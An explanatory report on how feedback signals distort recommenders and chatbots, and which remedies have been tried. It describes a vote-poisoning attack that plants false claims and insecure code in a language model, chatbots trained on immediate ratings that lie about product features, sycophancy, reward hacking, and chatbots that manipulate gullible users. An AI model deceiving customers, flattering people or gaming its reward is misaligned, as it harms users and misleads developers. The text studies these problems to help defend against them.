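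The third row shows the usual defence, *random exploration*, in which the system sometimes recommends something other than its current top choice. Exploration loses no likes here because the songs are equally good. If only 20% of listeners liked B, the 50 random plays of B would lose about 15 likes out of 500, but the app has to play B to find out which case applies.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this kind of loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user picked one item, based on their tastes and how high the recommender had ranked it. The researchers paired each user with the person who looked most similar in the recommender's data. For each pair, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either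 had chosen, then compared the result with the one under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

When the researchers trained each recommender only once, users' choices became slightly too alike, but this effect later faded. When they retrained it after every round, the choices became increasingly alike, with no matching gain in how much users valued them. This happened with all four standard methods but not with random recommendations. Users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had become most like someone else's.

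The loop also biases tests of new recommenders. Developers often check how well a new system predicts the choices in an old log, but the old recommender influenced those choices, so the test favours systems that resemble it. Chaney and colleagues advise developers to record what the system recommended as well as what people chose, which makes it easier to separate the recommender's influence from users' own preferences. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the data made users' choices less alike and more valuable to them.

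Exploration is a less reliable defence if recommendations also change what people like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation in which a recommender repeatedly chose five items out of 100. Each click slightly changed the user's interest in that item, increasing it for about half of the items. Every method except random recommendation, including two designed to explore, soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most.

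A little randomness could even speed up the narrowing. When the researchers added some to a recommender that was given the user's current interests, it found items whose appeal to her could grow faster than that of her existing favourites. Larger amounts slowed the narrowing. The best remedy they found was to keep exploring while also adding new items, so that no item had to be recommended too often. The drawback is that users keep getting unfamiliar items, many of which they won't like. The simulated users also never got bored, and Jiang and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether real services narrow people's interests.

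### Users who try to steer the system

Some people distort the data on purpose, like the Xiaohongshu and Douyin users who skipped or clicked to steer their feeds. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested how people's beliefs about a system affect what they do. The researchers analysed how 657 people used a music player they had built. It chose songs at random regardless of what participants did, and the researchers changed only what they told people.

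In an experiment with a music player, researchers told some participants before the second of two five-minute sessions that the player would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, and the second group 6.4. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and they skipped more songs within the first five seconds.

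Behaviour therefore depends partly on how people think a system learns. But the extra likes may just have been people expressing real preferences more often. The evidence of misleading signals comes from a survey after the experiment. One participant said they had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others said they avoid liking songs they enjoy because they don't want a feed full of similar ones. About 47% of participants described trying to influence recommendations on real services. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over ten runs.

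By contrast, *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will pick what they like best at the time. Both views could be right, because someone might steer her feed occasionally and otherwise choose normally. But even occasional steering can make an A/B test misleading. Cen and colleagues point out that a new recommender might get more likes because users are less happy with its suggestions and are trying harder to correct it.

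In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed TikTok users, and nearly 60% said they acted to influence their feeds. The researchers also modelled mathematically who has most reason to do so. In their model, the service shows random videos during a trial period, then recommends one kind of video. Everyone likes most mainstream videos, and the majority and the minority each also like a kind of their own.

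In the main example, the service recommends minority videos to anyone who watched one or who watched nothing during the trial, since majority users are more likely to find something to watch. Everyone else gets majority videos, so a minority user who watches only mainstream videos gets the wrong recommendations.

Suppose she likes 90% of both mainstream and minority videos, each video she likes is worth 1, and the later period counts double. The trial is short, with one video on average. If she watches the mainstream videos she likes, she gains 0.30 on average during the trial. But there is a 19.2% chance that she will watch a mainstream video and no minority one, which would later cost her 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The expected loss is

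0.192 × 1.8 = 0.35,

so she does better by skipping every mainstream video, including the ones she would enjoy. Majority users have no such reason to skip anything. When many minority users do this, they also hurt one another, because the data then exaggerate how different their tastes are.

Haupt and colleagues suggest telling users that watching mainstream videos won't affect their recommendations. If they believed this, people could watch those videos freely, but the service would learn nothing from those views. The service could also assume that the minority is larger than it appears in the data, but it would send more minority videos to people who don't want them.

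The researchers also argue that explicit feedback largely avoids the problem, because people can press a button without giving up a video they like. But the participant who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated shows that button presses can be misleading too.

Users who steer a recommender can sometimes help other users. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses recommenders that explore too little to learn what a minority likes. It finds that, under some conditions, majority users can improve the minority's recommendations without worsening their own by giving high ratings to items the minority prefers.

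### Votes that plant false claims

Some users may want to make a system worse for everyone. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one person's votes could plant a false claim in a language model that learns from user feedback. The attacker could choose what to ask and how to vote, but couldn't write the answers or change the training process. The researchers simulated a log of 2,000 examples, including 200 from the attacker, and used KTO, the method for learning from praise and complaints, to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on it.

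One false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. In a test with two options, the model chose the false option 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the attacker's prompts. The weaker attack therefore left the model at about chance. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the attack.

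The attack worked much less well on open questions. When asked what a wag is, the model gave its original answer. In a preliminary experiment with 5,000 hostile votes out of 10,000, only 16% of open-ended answers contained the planted content. Insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of open-ended answers after only 200 hostile votes. The researchers suggest that votes can strengthen a model's existing behaviour more easily than they can replace learned facts. With DPO instead of KTO, the effect on claims about invented things was much smaller, at about 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open answers.

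The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share of the data. The model chose false financial news over the truth 34% of the time without an attack, and 73% after training on 100 hostile votes mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples. This is probably because the ordinary examples concerned other subjects and so did nothing to counteract the false claim. The tests used simulated logs and small open models, and commercial systems may have safeguards that would stop such an attack.

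A natural defence is to limit how much any one user can affect training. Hillel and colleagues didn't test this, but their results suggest that developers should limit each user's number of votes instead of their share of the total, since 100 votes out of 10,100 would fall within a 1% limit. Limiting the number of votes can discard a lot of honest feedback. If 50 users cast 100 votes each and another 950 cast two each, a limit of five votes per user would discard 69% of all votes. An expert who corrected a hundred real mistakes would lose 95 of her corrections. An attacker could still cast 100 votes by opening 20 accounts.

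### Polite thanks for failed work

Honest users can also give feedback that trains a model to do the wrong thing. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied small language models that attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts judged successful. In most experiments, the model shopped for simulated customers in an online store and could score up to 100 points on a regular test.

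When the model learned from attempts selected by their true outcome, its score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When it judged its own attempts, it improved at first and then lost most of the gain. In another version, a separate model judged the attempts by reading each customer's reaction, but it sometimes mistook a customer's thanks for a failed attempt as approval. In three of five runs, the shopping model learned from one to three of these failed attempts on the first night. Its score fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, because it had mostly stopped buying anything.

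Kongsilp then had the judge first check whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. Before the change, the judge mistook 15.8% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, and afterwards only 1.0%. The test somewhat favoured the new judge, because the labelling guide for its training data included an example almost identical to one of the earlier failures.

The check also rejected more real approval. The judge recognised 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. The shopping model learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when it used the true outcome. After two weeks, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60, while the fifth had collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up. By day 60, the four had fallen to between 9 and 22. The cause is unclear. Having few examples may have contributed, but some models with even fewer kept their gains throughout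 an earlier two-week experiment.

The simulated shoppers knew whether they had received the right product. In a second set of experiments, the model worked in customer service, and customers couldn't see whether it had changed their booking or order correctly. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it approved were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of two models fell from 23% to 4%. False approval explains only part of this decline, since training on true outcomes also lowered the share, to 13%. That smaller drop may have happened because most of the successful examples came from airline tasks.

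Interpreting the customer's words more accurately can't solve this problem, because the customer doesn't know the answer. Similarly, the woman who wakes at four might thank the sleep assistant for its suggestion about coffee before she has tried it. In both cases, developers would have to check the result itself.

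## Which remedies have been tried, and do they work?

People often judge advice before they can know how it turned out. *Hindsight feedback* is a judgement given after the consequences of the advice are known or simulated.

### Judging advice after the outcome

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. The cheapest model doesn't list its resolution, and in this invented example there is a 20% chance that it is 8K. A suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the shop's chatbot claims that the cheap model is 8K and she becomes 90% sure of it, her rating at the end of the conversation reflects what she expects:

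0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

If shoppers rate the chatbot after unpacking the television, the average rating reflects what they got:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6.

If the chatbot admits it doesn't know and she buys nothing, both ratings are 0. Immediate ratings therefore reward the false claim, and later ratings reward the honest answer.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in a simulated shop. Real outcomes can take a long time to appear and can harm people, so they used a language model to simulate the outcomes. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. She then learns whether the purchase met her requirement before she says which of two shops served her better. Training favours the chatbot's replies in the conversation she preferred. The simulator works out the outcome without relying on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve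 the outcome by exaggerating.

Each shop sold three versions of a product. The chatbot could see their features, but the customer had to ask. She needed one particular feature and usually wanted the lowest price. The researchers measured how well she did with this formula:

- if the product has the feature, utility = lowest price of any product with the feature / price she paid
- if it doesn't, utility = −1
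- if she buys nothing, utility = 0.

In one example, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,860 and $1,438, and a third, at $1,010, had no listed resolution. Buying the $1,438 television gives a utility of 1, compared with 0.77 for the $1,860 one and −1 for the $1,010 one. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 television had 8K and recommended it, while one trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

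The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B after training, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the customer judged the service | Simulator | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the outcome | The chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the model was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training but utility fell, until customers would have done better to buy nothing. Both rose when the ratings were given with hindsight. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated advice about restaurants and online courses.

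They also tested two versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot and decided whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and chose whether to keep it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
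| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that compared ratings at the end of the conversation would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots. The study shows that such a chatbot can mislead people. But it took about five minutes and nobody bought anything, so it doesn't show how people would rate one after living with a purchase.

### What hindsight can miss

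The chatbot can't influence the simulator, but the simulator can still be wrong. Suppose it predicts that a sleep supplement helps 60% of people, when the true figure is 10%, and correctly predicts that giving up coffee helps 30%. Training would then favour the supplement. Using the weaker simulator did little harm in the shop, but the outcome there depended on a list of product features, and nobody has a comparable list for the woman who wakes at four.

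Customers can also misjudge a real outcome. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told her that the $950 one was the only suitable choice. She bought it and it had the right racks, so she couldn't tell from the outcome that she had overpaid. Liang and colleagues also tried showing customers full information about every product, which brought ratings and utility closer together. For sleep advice, that would mean knowing how the user would have slept after following each alternative.

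Hindsight feedback doesn't show whether the advice made a difference either. A user may thank the assistant for better sleep that she would have had anyway, and only a comparison, such as withholding advice at random, can reveal this. She may also be judging by standards that the system has changed, as Bob does in Carroll and colleagues' example.

Another choice is how long to wait. Liang and colleagues prove that a person's judgement of an outcome approaches its full value as they see more of it. If each day matters 90% as much as the day before, someone who has seen the first ten days after the decision day could be missing up to 31% of the possible difference in value. After thirty days, the maximum falls to about 4%. The proof doesn't cover errors in the simulation.

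### Asking people what they want to see

A simpler remedy, used in recommender systems, is to ask people about individual posts or videos. A service can't ask about everything, so it trains a model to predict the answers and adds the predictions to its ranking formula, as YouTube did with its star ratings.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for roughly 4% of the variation. Differently worded questions, such as "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", can also get quite different answers. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether people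 would call them worth their time reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests. According to the survey, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matching a viewer's interests really did. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

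The rise in survey ratings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was trained to predict answers to the same question. The rise in engagement is good for Meta, but it doesn't show that the remedy works.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. In *Retentive Relevance*, they found that adding the answers to a model of people's behaviour raised its accuracy in predicting who would return the next day from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the viewer's time left accuracy at 78%. Using the new question in ranking for 14 days raised sessions per user by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, and reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

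These results show a risk in keeping whichever survey question best predicts retention. A company that did so would drop the one about whether the video was worth watching. The question it kept would mostly be another measure of retention, since someone who expects to keep scrolling against her better judgement can truthfully answer "very likely".

### Letting people design the feed

People can also describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who were interviewed about their wishes preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. Those who filled in a structured form instead were almost evenly divided. The interview seems to matter, but even interviewed participants preferred the resulting feed less than half the time.

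*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to arrange news feeds themselves. The feeds they made resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than random feeds did. The participants' feeds included about as many posts from the other political side, whereas Milli and colleagues had found that following stated preferences reduced such posts. Both studies used small pools of content, so neither settles what would happen on a whole platform.

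Milli and colleagues also found a way to avoid the narrowing in their data. Many tweets had the same score for whether the user wanted to see them. When they broke these ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to political opponents, instead of at random, the simulated feed became much less hostile without showing more tweets from the user's own side.

Platforms already offer users controls, but Cunningham and colleagues report that, apart from following accounts, usually no more than a few percent of users use them. Even a small number of complaints can be useful. At Facebook, a model trained on actions such as closing a post with the X in its corner reduced inflammatory viral content by 8–10%.

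Ashton and Franklin suggest asking people about changes in their tastes before the changes happen, much as film classifications warn viewers before they watch. For example, a recommender could show a user a message saying that she seems to like 1970s musicals and let her choose whether to see more. They report no experiment, and they acknowledge that a system could also influence which tastes people want to have.

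### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A platform can also promote posts for qualities such as compassion or reasoning. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of doing this with 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed people's feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election, while a control group kept the platforms' normal ranking. Surveys measured the results but did not influence the ranking.

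| Outcome, averaged over the five rankings | Change |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between political sides | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth towards one's own and the other party (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Quality of experience on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |

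The researchers also measured well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence, and found no clear effect on any of them. Two rankings reduced hostility most clearly. One added posts from reliable news sources, and the other promoted constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage.

The paper's full title describes less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", but this is true only of X. People spent slightly less time on the other two platforms, and the new feeds were slightly less pleasant to use. The project's lead suggests in Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that more news about political opponents may simply be "a downer". A remedy that helps society can therefore slightly reduce both engagement and satisfaction, and a company that ranks by either measure might reject it.

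The effect on polarisation is small and could be due to chance, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, at least one of the ten would pass the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time. Similar experiments make chance a less likely explanation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), X users who saw fewer hostile political posts also felt warmer towards the other side, by about two points according to Stray and colleagues. The effect of the Challenge might be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings, because the extension worked only on computers and gave people no reason to change what they posted.

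### Weighted sums and floors

Developers with several signals need a rule for combining them. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which lets a large enough gain on one signal make up for any loss on another. A *floor* is a minimum level for a signal, and gains on other signals can't make up for falling below it. This table compares three invented replies to the woman who wakes at four.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Approval | Helpfulness + 0.5 × approval |
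|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about her medication | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.950 |
| Gives one tip and asks about her medication | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.975 |
| Sympathises warmly and says good night | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.025 |

Saying good night gets the highest weighted sum, because the gain in approval outweighs the loss of helpfulness. If the assistant instead maximises approval among replies with a helpfulness of at least 0.70, it gives a tip and asks about her medication.

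Lowering the weight on approval to 0.3 would also prevent the bad trade in this example, because the weighted sum would then favour the first reply. But the right weight depends on how much approval the system can find, and training searches for replies that earn more of it. With a floor, no amount of approval can make up for a reply that falls below it.

It matters whether the floor applies to each reply or to the average. Developers can enforce an average floor by training on

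approval + *λ* × (helpfulness − 0.70),

and raising the weight *λ* whenever average helpfulness falls below 0.70. But an assistant could meet this floor by giving the second reply 75% of the time and saying good night the other 25%, since

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.70.

Average approval would be 0.575, higher than if the model always gave the second reply. The unhelpful quarter of replies could also go to the same people every time, just as Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave such replies to its most gullible users. Setting a minimum helpfulness score for each reply prevents this, if the score is accurate for everyone.

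Han and colleagues' results at Meta show how a minimum helpfulness score might work as a rule for releases. A minimum of 1.45 would have blocked the version with the most weight on hearts but allowed the one with moderate weight, even though that version had also begun saying goodbye more often. Such a rule protects only what the score measures, and it gives the system no incentive to score above the minimum.

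Bakhshi and colleagues limit a signal's influence in another way. If the predicted chance that someone wants to return for similar posts is above 76%, the post gets the same boost however high the prediction is. Below 38%, the post loses points in proportion to the shortfall, and in between its score doesn't change. Developers can also repair individual rewards after a failure, as Cursor did when Composer learned to avoid penalties, but they have to notice the failure first.

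### Keeping some measures out of training

Developers can guard against reward hacking by keeping some measures of outcomes out of the reward. In the simulated shop, utility was kept out, and it was the only measure that showed satisfied customers were worse off. Safety filters need a similar check, because Williams and colleagues found that filtering the training data sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

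A measure can also lose its independence when developers use it to choose between versions. If they test 20 equally good versions with a survey whose random error is typically one point, the winner will score about 1.9 points above average by luck alone. To find out how good it really is, they need to survey new users or use a different measure.

Running a test for longer is another way to keep a check independent, because effects can reverse after a short test ends. Cunningham and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer protections against clickbait and similar content. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months. A company that tested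 either change for only two weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even if it cared only about engagement.

Broad outcomes such as well-being are harder to use. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move them by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 6,300 people per group at the usual error rates. Facebook found no change in well-being when it surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking in 2018. Platform staff had more success with narrow outcomes, such as whether strangers were sending teenagers unwanted messages.

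Some harms also develop too slowly to show up in tests of single replies. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them through diaries and later interviews. Many had begun with practical tasks and drifted into personal conversations without noticing. The researchers argue that safety checks should follow people over time and that companies should be accountable for the incentives behind their chatbots' design. The participants were already regular users, so the study can't show how common this drift is.

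### Reviewers who can stop a release

People can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model anyway, but later committed to blocking releases over behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early.

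This addresses the decision that failed in April 2025, but reviewers have limits. A few testers are unlikely to find behaviour that appears with only 2% of users. Volunteers for an early version may be unusually enthusiastic about the product and so more likely to enjoy flattery. The hardest cases will be when a reviewer has only a vague doubt and the A/B test shows a large gain. A company would show its commitment by holding back the popular version in those cases, but outsiders would rarely hear whether it did.

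### What companies say they optimise

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people did what they came to do. It adds that it pays attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

Kleinberg and colleagues explain why a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session, but people can return for reasons other than value. Some participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study used a chatbot because they couldn't afford a therapist, and kept using it although they worried about becoming dependent. One said she wished she had a person to talk to instead, but a measure based on return visits would still have counted her visits in the chatbot's favour.

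It is also unclear what a promise not to optimise for something covers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can pursue a goal.

| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | What a user sees next | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |
| Launch test, usually 1–2 weeks | Whether to release a change | Changes in clicks, views and quality |
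| Long comparison, usually 6–12 months | Whether a team has met its goal | Changes in daily users, views and quality |
| Company goal | What the whole company works towards | Daily users, revenue |

For a chatbot, the training reward takes the place of the ranking formula. If a company made a promise about that reward, it could still pursue return visits when choosing which version to release, as OpenAI employees described.

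Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it either. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The rule did give outsiders a standard to hold the company to. They can test whether a chatbot flatters people, but they can't see how much each signal counts in its reward or which results the company relied on when deciding to release it.

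Social media feeds are easier to examine because a browser extension can change them without the platform's help, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Members of that project are now building open-source recommendation software for Bluesky and related apps, which would let anyone inspect the ranking.

Courts can also reveal internal evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 Meta document, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, while 35% left it on when it was the default. A company can therefore keep a promise of user control by offering a choice, and still change almost nothing.

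Laws can set limits that don't depend on a company's promises. In 2022, Ashton and Franklin noted that the European Union's draft AI Act would make some algorithmic manipulation illegal. To enforce such a ban, a regulator has to establish what a system did to people, which is hard for the same reasons that measuring the effect of advice is hard. A rule about a design feature, such as whether like counts are hidden by default, is much easier to check, but a company can follow it and still train its system on engagement.
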